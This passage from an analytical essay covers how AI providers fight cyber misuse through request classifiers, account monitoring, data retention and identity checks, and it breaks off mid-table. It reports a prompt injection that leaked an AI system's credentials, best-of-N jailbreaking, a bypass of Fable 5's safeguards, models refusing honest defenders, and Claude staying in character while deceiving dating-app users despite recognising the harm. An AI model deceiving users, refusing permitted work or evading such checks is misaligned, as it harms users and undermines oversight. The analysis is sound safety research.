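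Security researchers also do much of what these operators asked Claude to do. The operators loaded the software of firewalls and similar devices into analysis tools, had agents look for flaws and tested their findings on copies in their own laboratory. In one month, one automated workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws that the manufacturers did not know about. A researcher who meant to report the flaws could have sent the same requests. The group differed from such a researcher in its other activities, which included attempts to break into the same kinds of device at government organisations.

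The group also kept records of targets, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that Claude could resume a campaign in a new session. A question about a firewall's code was ambiguous on its own, but much less so when it came with a list of foreign ministries and their passwords. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity.

### Working through someone else's account

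All of these attackers could have opened their own accounts, and some did. Others steal accounts, and Anthropic gives three reasons. Attackers can resell a stolen key, and prices for AI accounts have more than doubled this year, according to SecurityBrief. They can also use it to run a heavy workload at someone else's expense. Finally, the provider's records attribute the attacker's activity to the key's owner.

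In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. A program the activist had written searched public software packages for keys that companies had accidentally left in them, tested the keys and spread its requests across them, so that the traffic mixed with the rightful owners'. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the activist got inside at least 14 of them. The stolen material included party donors' details, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The activist combined some of it with data from older breaches and built a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a particular political movement.

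A company that left a key in a software package might have noticed a larger bill. The political parties could see the intrusions but had no reason to connect them with an unrelated company's AI account. Anthropic could see the requests, but they arrived under the names of legitimate customers who had leaked their keys.

Thieves have also begun to attack AI companies for their keys. A Russian-speaking criminal or group broke into hotel-booking and financial companies, demanding between $1.5 million and $2.5 million in one extortion attempt. The attacker then targeted a company that used AI to evaluate material automatically. By planting instructions in something the AI system would read, a technique called prompt injection, the attacker got the system to output the credentials it held, including keys for several AI providers. The attacker switched to those keys at once to continue attacking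 the company and others. Another campaign targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated aim was to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed.

Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used one victim's AI key for about three weeks. They used it to break into a French retail chain, continue attacking a non-profit organisation and work on a website that sold stolen payment cards. Anthropic found that all the AI keys the group stole came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's own.

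In March 2026 criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects a company's software to several AI providers. According to Google's May report, the incident could have exposed a considerable number of AI keys. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who used a leaked access token to set up new AI services inside the victim's own cloud account. A malicious program that Google calls QUIETVAULT lives off the land instead of stealing an AI key. It uses AI tools already on the infected computer to search for other passwords and tokens.

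#### What a ban costs the owner

Collateral cost is higher when the account is hijacked. In the earlier example, V was only $100 a day because the account holder was probably the attacker. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the account holder is honest, so V is the full $1,000 a day that a ban costs an honest customer, even if the provider is certain that an attack is under way. A hijacked account therefore protects attackers in the same way a popular service does, because banning it hurts the customer, just as blocking OpenAI or Google hurts a company's own staff.

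The provider can often cancel just the stolen key. If the owner needs six hours to replace the key in its software, canceling it costs $250 once instead of $1,000 every day. The owner may welcome this because it also stops the fraudulent bill. But if an attacker rotates through 20 stolen keys, as the French activist's program was designed to do with the keys it found, stopping that attacker interrupts service for 20 customers and costs $5,000. A new key also doesn't help if the thief is still inside the owner's systems. Anthropic describes one criminal scheme in which malware stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thief each new login after the victim reset the old one.

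### The trade in disguised access

Attackers who don't want to steal keys can buy access or create accounts in bulk. Google's May report describes tools and services for this purpose. Some open accounts automatically and get past the puzzles and text-message checks meant to keep bots out. Others disguise the browser so that a hundred sign-ups from one machine appear to come from a hundred different people. Gateways then combine the accounts behind a single connection, and management consoles show the operator which accounts are working and how much of their allowance is left.

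An account pool is a set of accounts that one operator rotates through so that no single ban or limit stops the work. Pools also save money because many new accounts come with a free trial. Google saw a China-linked group try to use a script that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another China-linked group, which mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used tools that pool accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

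Suppose an operator needs 20,000 requests a day. That volume would attract attention if it came from one account, and several requests a second was part of the pattern in the 2025 espionage campaign. Spread over 100 accounts, it is only 200 requests each, and no account need look unusual. A provider that judges accounts separately sees 100 modest customers, so it has to work out which accounts belong together. Google suggests looking for the network infrastructure that the gateways use. That is a useful clue but not proof, because many of these gateways also have honest uses. For example, a company that buys from several AI providers may want to manage all its keys in one place.

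Proxy resellers sell access to a model through accounts they hold, so the provider cannot see who the real user is. Anthropic says that these services, which it also calls "transfer stations", create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and also sell access through stolen keys. Chinese AI developers have used them for illicit distillation, the covert bulk collection of a model's answers to train a rival. Many other customers have simpler reasons. Google notes that some open-source software for managing pooled keys is popular with people in countries that censor the internet, and that attackers regularly steal the keys it contains.

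A reseller's customers may not know which model they are using. In 2025 and early 2026 criminals could buy a tool called Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private model built for offensive hacking. Google found that it ran on several commercial models, including Gemini, which buyers reached through the seller's accounts. Google disabled those accounts. Anthropic investigated a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal the customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers.

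One fraud from April 2026 combined hidden identities with innocent-looking requests. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real ones. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to someone who did not exist. In a few conversations, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Most of the accounts the studio used belonged to Chinese proxy networks, so their registration details did not identify the studio either.

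Closing a reseller's accounts cuts off everyone who was using them, as closing Tor's account with Google would have done. Anthropic can do this with less hesitation than Google might have felt, because many of the people who lose access are in China, Russia or Iran, where it doesn't sell Claude. But if the reseller has mixed keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers into its pool, a ban meant for the reseller also cuts off those customers.

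## The case for policing each request

A safeguard that blocks individual requests does less collateral harm than a ban, because it leaves the account open. It also works the same way whichever account a request comes through, so an operator gains nothing by pooling accounts, and a reseller's hidden customers face the same check as everyone else.

The filter also acts before the model answers, so refusing a request early in an attack can stop the attack before it does any damage. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could ban accounts only after the pattern of activity had exposed the group, which still broke into a handful of organisations.

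Users also keep more of their privacy. Nobody has to send a passport or show that they work for a known company, so a self-taught bug hunter gets the same answer as a government contractor. The provider doesn't need a history of each customer's requests. OpenAI agrees not to retain the data of some business customers, and its *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company screens those customers' requests one by one, in addition to its usual limits on suspicious accounts.

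### From a written policy to a blocked request

Providers usually build these safeguards by writing a detailed policy, producing examples of requests that break it, and training models on those examples to refuse or flag similar requests (Linder, Segal and colleagues, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, 2026). They also publish rules for their customers. The table compares the cybersecurity clauses of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

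| Provider | What it forbids | What it allows for authorised testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Finding or exploiting flaws "without authorization of the system owner"; malware, ransomware and denial-of-service attacks | Security research and testing on systems the user owns, has permission to test, or can test under a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) |
| OpenAI | "malicious or abusive cyber activity"; "unsolicited safety testing"; "circumventing our safeguards" | No general clause; OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners, case by case |
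| Google | Content that facilitates "Spam, phishing, or malware" or disrupts anyone's services | No clause; Google may make exceptions for education or science, or where the public benefit is much greater than the harm |

Anthropic's rules are the most explicit about honest testers. OpenAI comes closer to them in its instructions for approved security users, which limit requests to systems the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. But "authorization" and "malicious" describe the user's situation, which a filter has to judge mostly from text.

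The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that runs alongside the main model and estimates whether a request is harmful. The provider chooses how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic sorted security work into four categories for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). They allow many low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still block a large fraction. They should not block benign work, such as installing security updates.

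A less capable model may still answer a blocked request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with everything else those models read, including files and search results. If the classifiers flag offensive security work, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which may also block the request. For some of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI delays the answer while it runs an extra check, and may offer the user a retry with a less capable model.

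Both companies tell users that a block does not necessarily mean they broke the rules. In effect, they acknowledge that their filters block more than their policies forbid.

### The same words from a tester and a thief

Suppose a software company hires a tester, and a thief steals a copy of the same company's code. Each gives the code to a model and writes, "Find the flaws in this code and show that one of them can be exploited." The provider's classifier gives both requests a score of 0.6, where 1 means certainly harmful. If the provider blocks only requests that score above 0.7, it helps both the thief and the tester, and if it lowers the threshold to 0.5, it blocks them both.

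A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because it would give identical texts the same score. The tester could mention the contract, but the thief could make the same claim, just as the espionage group claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic says context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

The provider can still ask whether refusing such requests does more good than harm. Let p be the chance that the sender is an attacker, h the harm an attacker would do with the answer, c the cost to an honest user of a refusal, and d the share of the harm that would happen anyway with another tool. Refusing pays only if

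p(1 − d)h > (1 − p)c

The inequality from the first section also applies to a single request. Suppose one sender in 1,000 is an attacker and a refusal costs an honest user $50 in lost time. If the attacker had no other tool, refusing would be worthwhile only if answering would lead to more than $49,950 of harm (999 × $50). If half the harm would happen anyway, the total would have to exceed $99,900. An attack on a hospital could easily do that much damage, while one on a hobbyist's website probably would not. Sorting requests by how much harm they could do, as Anthropic does, therefore makes more sense than applying a single threshold to all of them.

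Anthropic deliberately sets a low threshold for blocking requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests it blocks although they are probably harmless, and says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that trick a model or its classifiers. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, but one that gets only slightly past the threshold may only get through requests that are probably harmless anyway.

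Falling back to a weaker model lowers c, because a weaker answer is usually better than none. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself on the Agents' Last Exam test. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap may overstate what a user loses. But an attacker gets the weaker answer too, and any harm it makes possible belongs in d.

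Anthropic's rule on finding software flaws aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow much of the rest. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. By the rule's reasoning, blocking the technique would achieve little. But the researchers' report had led to a US export-control order that took Fable 5 offline, and Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It said the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

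### What defenders lose

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse honest defenders. They used 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused or evaded 291 of the requests (12.2 per cent). The rate ranged from 6.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

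The models refused some of the most useful requests most often, including 43.8 per cent of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware. They refused none of the requests about reading logs. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the others.

Students who said they had permission were refused 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for those who didn't mention it. The claim itself seems to have counted against them, because the rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent when the researchers reworded the same requests to remove it. Comparing the same requests matters because students may mention permission when they ask for something sensitive. Attackers often make the same claim, so there is some reason to distrust it, but mentioning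 a real contract also made an honest tester more likely to be refused.

All three models in the study date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The requests also came only from defenders, so the study could not measure how many attackers the same caution would have stopped.

Linder and colleagues would judge the technical content of a request and ignore what users say about their purpose. They found that three leading models refused a request but carried it out when it had a different introduction. Under their proposal, experts rate how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much damage the attack could do, how much skill the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often honest users ask for it. For example, many administrators need to make a program start automatically on Windows, and the risk is low. Few people need to do this on a particular Cisco network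 device, where it takes expert skill and an intruder is harder to detect. Three standard ways of classifying attacks put both requests in the same category, but the five ratings separate them. Ratings like these could spare some defenders from refusals, but Linder and colleagues have not yet built a system that assigns them automatically, and experts sometimes disagree about them. The ratings also can't distinguish a tester from a thief who makes the same request.

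Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in one of OpenAI's security tests, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presented this as better refusal of inappropriate requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that limiting the model's security abilities would block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but it could still refuse more harmless security requests.

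When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Most of those sessions presumably had nothing to do with security, so the rate for security researchers could be much higher. Anthropic also charges for certain blocked requests in three categories, including biology, because its classifiers make the fewest mistakes there. Cybersecurity is not one of the three, which suggests the classifiers make more mistakes on security requests.

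#### Complaints and responses

In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from security researchers that once Claude's safeguards had flagged something in a Claude Code conversation, they could block even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again. One called the experience "absolutely obnoxious". The security blogger Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described a block that came with a link to an application form. Helton applied and got Anthropic's approval for dual-use work a few days later. OpenAI's partners had similar trouble, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company responded with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions for users who passed its highest level of checks.

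Providers have also tried to block fewer legitimate requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that after Fable 5 returned in July, users complained about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic later adjusted the biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests. That is encouraging, although Anthropic's classifiers already made relatively few mistakes in biology.

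For security work, Anthropic has tried to draw the line where defenders and attackers tend to differ. Opus 5 will search source code for flaws, but its safeguards may step in when a user asks it to search a finished program without the source code. A plausible reason is that companies have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the finished program. Having the source code is an imperfect sign of good intent, because the thief in the earlier example had it and honest researchers often study finished products they have bought.

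Ordinary users still run into trouble with legitimate work. Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers should not block benign uses such as taking malware apart to study it. Yet its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, warns that safeguards may interrupt malware analysis and advises affected professionals to apply for trusted access. Anthropic also says that its work on reducing mistaken blocks includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals". A filter that does this no longer treats every user alike, and could give the tester and the thief different answers to the same request.

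### Requests with no innocent explanation

The main objection to judging requests one at a time is that an attacker can assemble a harmful operation from steps that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues accept this and recommend combining their framework with controls that work across requests.

Supporters reply that some steps have no innocent explanation. However an attacker divides up an extortion scheme, some part of it has to lock the victim's files and demand payment. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, since replaced, described ransomware and mass data theft as activities with almost no legitimate use. Anthropic blocked both by default, and the block stayed in place even for security professionals approved through the usual application.

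*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives some idea of how much abuse such a rule might reach. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67 per cent) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, a task that closely resembles a hired tester's work. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts, so higher-risk users were asking for some of the most ambiguous help. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail to analyse. It also counts accounts rather than requests, and an account may have developed malware without any single request revealing it. HONESTCUE, for example, requested code that ordinary installers also use.

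Stealing data in bulk is a weaker example than ransomware, which is easier to ban outright because few honest users need a program that locks somebody else's files and demands money. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly practise some of the techniques on its prohibited list, including moving data out of a network. Whether a transfer is theft also depends on who owns the data, which a request may not reveal. A company that wants to copy its customer database to a new cloud provider could send much the same request as someone stealing it.

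## The case for monitoring accounts over time

A company copying its customer database to a new cloud provider and a thief stealing the same database may send the same request, but their accounts will rarely have the same history. The company's account probably shows months of work on its own systems, while the thief's may show a search for a way in, a list of stolen passwords and, a day later, a question about selling customer records. Supporters of account-level monitoring want providers to consider that history because weeks of activity are much harder to disguise than one message.

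OpenAI's head of product policy gave reporters a similar example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

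Some harm is visible only across many requests. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. A security researcher might send Gemini a prompt to analyse a known software flaw or test code for exploiting one, but Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts of this kind.

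Repetition can also defeat a filter. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings until one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time. A filter that checks each request separately can't detect this pattern, but a monitor that tracks accounts over time would flag one with nearly 300 blocked requests in an afternoon.

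Monitoring also helps a provider avoid blocking legitimate customers. A filter could stop the thief with the stolen code only by blocking the honest tester too, but a provider can ban the thief's account without affecting the tester.

The drawback of monitoring accounts over time is that a pattern takes time to form, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed. Influence operations, which covertly use fake accounts or news sites to sway opinion, give a provider more time. Anthropic notes that a social network usually notices such a campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas an AI provider may see the operators planning it. The ban may still come late, as when a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, although most of those Anthropic found drew little response from real readers.

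### From a warning sign to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The process can start with the company's own detection tools, its enforcement staff, a partner or outside publications. For example, a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a Russian speaker producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of that person's requests looked like the work of a local journalist.

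Automatic detection relies on the content of conversations and on metadata. Content classifiers score what the user writes and what the model answers. Metadata is the information around the text, such as how the customer paid, which network the requests came from and what details the customer gave at sign-up. One group of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet lines. Many honest customers do one of these things, but the combination looks suspicious. Anthropic says that it uses metadata and looks for "signals of irregular activity", but it doesn't list the signals or explain how it weighs them.

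A provider then needs a way to review long stretches of activity without assigning a person to every account. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic described one they had built for Claude's computer-use feature, which lets the model operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

1. A model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and its answer. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the summary to a few hundred. It records what the user wanted, any effects in the real world and details such as the language.
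2. The model then summarises hundreds of those summaries together, usually all from one user. This report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns a harm tier, following written definitions and examples. Staff use the tiers to decide which reports to examine first.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and staff then decide whether to warn or ban the user.

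The random sample matters because the model chose the citations and could have picked unrepresentative ones. The instructions also tell the model to flag obvious harm that the definitions leave out, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions didn't cover.

Staff compared summaries with the original interactions, which came from both real use and Anthropic's own tests. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, for deciding whether the activity was harmful. These ratings apply to summaries of single interactions, written by a 2024 model. The longer reports are harder to grade because they draw conclusions about a user's conduct. Sumers and colleagues compared those reports with the reviewers' decisions but published no figures. They also withheld the summariser's instructions, since an attacker who knew them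 could write requests that mislead it.

At that point the worst abuse they had found, apart from activity by known testers, was a little advertising spam on online marketplaces. Later cases show why a provider would want a record of the sequence of an account's activity. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, identified by both automated safeguards and investigators, and found that the highest-risk users often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they asked about. The 2025 espionage group used 30 techniques, while some accounts with low risk scores used more. The group stood out because its software chained the steps together with little human help.

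OpenAI and Google have published less about how they do this. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) shows how far an OpenAI investigation can spread from a few social media posts written with ChatGPT. The posts promoted a self-described expert institute, whose website carried copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. They would have looked like ordinary marketing to anyone who had not checked the institute. Google says it disables malicious accounts, but its reports describe what their users did in far more detail than how Google found them.

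Work often continues after a ban. After the dating-app fraud described earlier, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their app store checks, and told other AI companies that the studio was using their models too. In the ShinyHunters case, it contacted victims, industry partners and governments. Warning a victim can do more good than the ban, because an intruder who loses access to Claude may still have the victim's passwords.

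### Finding the organisation behind the accounts

Some account pools are so large that each account looks insignificant. Several Chinese AI developers used such pools to collect Claude's answers for illicit distillation. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, sent Claude almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13, which is fewer than many individual programmers send in a morning.

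The dates, payments and network addresses of such accounts can reveal the connection, and so can the work done with them. An operator in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. One program produced all of it, always requesting 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Investigators traced the hosting set-up shared by the French agency's 70 sites to a single operator. The sites once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Iranian propagandists hid behind foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from), but named their institutions and job titles in their conversations with Claude.

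Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious activity to a specific organisation instead of banning proxy accounts individually. Alibaba's campaign, the largest of its kind that Anthropic has measured, shows why. It used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. A provider that knows who is responsible can look for the same prompts and methods elsewhere, instead of starting again with the new accounts as it would if it had treated the bans as 5,000 separate cases.

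Attribution also lets a provider ban accounts that have not yet done anything suspicious. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned the accounts the studio's employees held in their own names as well as the disposable ones. After banning the Bangladeshi operator, Anthropic built detection based on the program's behavior because it expected the operator to return.

One mistaken attribution can affect many accounts. In the earlier example, a provider that was 90 per cent sure it had found an attacker faced a V of $100 a day for banning one account. If the provider links 200 such accounts to one attacker with the same confidence, V for banning them all is $20,000 a day. There is a 90 per cent chance that no honest customer loses anything, and a 10 per cent chance that 200 of them lose their service at once.

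A shared network is also weaker evidence than it seems that accounts work for the same company, since many organisations rent from the same resellers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators who relied on the network alone would have attributed all three companies' activity to one. Anthropic says it attributes activity "where the evidence allows", but outsiders can't tell from this how much evidence it requires.

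### What a provider cannot see

All of this depends on having the text of past requests. Many businesses have paid for zero data retention, under which the provider's software checks each request as it arrives and the provider then discards both the request and the answer. Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results for these customers, so it can notice when an account sets them off often. But those results don't show what the user was doing, and the click farm would not have set off the classifiers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, which its one-by-one checks for these customers could miss.

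Anthropic responded in June 2026 by ending zero retention for its most capable models. It would keep for 30 days the prompts and answers from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners. Anthropic expected customers to dislike this and worried about losing business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns across interactions while keeping the promise of zero retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed course less than three months after the rule began.

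According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the retention rule remains the default for every version of Fable and Mythos, including the 5.2 models released in November, so the change is narrower than that headline suggests. Eligible businesses can use Fable with zero retention for internal work while they move to a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that this system entered public beta on 23 November.

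| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | What the checks cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud company that sells the model, for at least 30 days | Patterns across many requests |
| Anthropic's zero data retention | Nowhere after processing, apart from exceptions for law and misuse | Single requests, plus a record of classifier results |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage, if the customer chooses | Patterns across many requests; the customer's staff can review the alerts |
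| OpenAI's zero data retention | Nowhere after processing, apart from suspected child-abuse images | Single interactions |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under keys the customer controls | Related interactions; OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal |

Under Anthropic's new system, automated monitors scan a moving window of recent traffic in the customer's storage and create a "Safety Case" when they find something. The Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The customer's security team looks up the conversations and reports back to Anthropic. This suits a bank whose key has been stolen or whose AI agent has gone beyond its instructions, because the bank knows what its staff should be doing. It works poorly if the customer is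 dishonest, because the alerts then go to the people Anthropic would want to investigate. Restricting the system to approved businesses reduces that risk. Customers must also find people to deal with the alerts (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully explained what linking accounts would require. Anthropic's announcement of its system, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, says that sophisticated misuse can spread across sessions and accounts, but it doesn't say whether the monitors can compare one customer's logs with another's. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the technical details of OpenAI's system were not public when the company announced it.

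An attack can also last longer than a 30-day record. The intruders Microsoft found using OpenAI's service had been in their victim's network for several months. If an attacker scouts a target in March and returns in May, the record of the March activity will be gone unless it was flagged, in which case Anthropic may have kept it longer.

#### Other companies in between

Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that when a business that previously had zero retention uses Fable through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the cloud company keeps the saved text. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Amazon and Google also run the monitoring on their platforms. An attacker who split an operation across Anthropic, Amazon and Google accounts would leave part of the record with each company, and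 someone would have to combine the parts.

Many of an AI provider's customers have users of their own. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant built on Claude, and its 10,000 users each send 20 requests a day through the company's one API key, for a total of 200,000. If the provider summarised these requests 500 at a time, it would produce 400 reports a day. If one user were an attacker who made 200 of those requests, the attacker would appear, on average, once in every two reports, so hardly any report would contain enough of the attack to show a pattern. Banning the account would also cut off the other 9,999 users.

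The provider could ask the company to tag each request with an anonymous code for the user who sent it, then summarise requests by code instead of by account. This would make the pattern visible again, as long as the company's sign-up checks stop the attacker from getting a new code every day. Anthropic lets some products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own business customers, which complicates this further.

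Hijacked accounts pose a different problem because the attacker's requests are mixed into the honest owner's history. Monitoring can still help, since the provider can compare new requests with the owner's past use. Anthropic's new system monitors for signs of stolen keys, among other patterns.

### Reading private work

One objection to monitoring is that software reads everything a customer writes, including draft contracts, medical questions and unfinished novels, and that some of it may reach a stranger or the police. Monitoring has to keep the text and build up a picture of the person, whereas a request filter reads the text but need not do either. Banks, hospitals and law firms also object on legal grounds, because rules restrict who may see privileged documents or patients' records.

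Providers reply that few people see the text. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read conversations retained under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. The same access limits apply to its summaries of an account's activity, which matters because a summary of someone's month can reveal more than any single message.

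Anthropic also has a system called Clio, which summarises and groups conversations from many users to show how people use Claude. It can reveal a new kind of abuse without anyone studying a particular person. But before a provider can ban anyone, it has to examine individual accounts. Sumers and colleagues built a tool that does this, and only Anthropic's safeguards team uses it.

These limits do more to stop curious employees from reading users' conversations than to restrict what providers report to the authorities. US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers it has promised zero retention. Beyond that duty, providers have a good deal of discretion over what they report. Anthropic says it shares its findings with governments "when relevant", which gives a crime novelist or a security researcher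 little idea of what would lead to a report.

The strongest protections also go to the customers with the most bargaining power. Anthropic designed its new system with more than 100 businesses and consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100. Those customers can hold their own encryption keys and choose their own reviewers. People on Anthropic's consumer plans, who may include freelance journalists protecting sources, can do neither. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero retention does not cover its Free, Go, Plus or Pro users either.

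Monitoring can expose people who never chose to deal with the provider. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. Anthropic's public report on those campaigns describes an engineer whose requests contained internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies, and someone whose requests revealed the login details for a Russian government database. The report names neither person. Moonshot and DeepSeek caused the exposure, and only monitoring revealed it. But that meant Anthropic's investigators examined the work of people who thought they were using a different company's model.

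Linking accounts also makes it harder for people to stay anonymous, including those with good reasons to. The Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers because they could not otherwise reach Claude from Iran. An Iranian student or dissident would have to do the same, and their metadata would look much like the propagandists' metadata, so someone would have to examine the conversations to tell them apart.

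## The case for checking who the customer is

Monitoring relies on a customer's history, and a new customer has none. If a hired tester and a thief both open accounts this morning and give a model the same company's code, their accounts will look as similar as their requests. Only the tester has a contract with the software company. The thief could claim to have one, but would have to forge it if asked to show it.

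### What a check changes

A provider that knows who its customers are can answer the same request differently for different customers. In the earlier example, one sender in 1,000 was an attacker, a refusal cost an honest user $50 and the attacker had no other tool. Suppose the provider now checks identities, and customers who pass send 90 per cent of honest requests but only 5 per cent of attackers' requests. A million requests then divide as follows.

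| Sender | Honest requests | Attackers' requests | Refuse if an answer would do more harm than |
|---|---|---|---|
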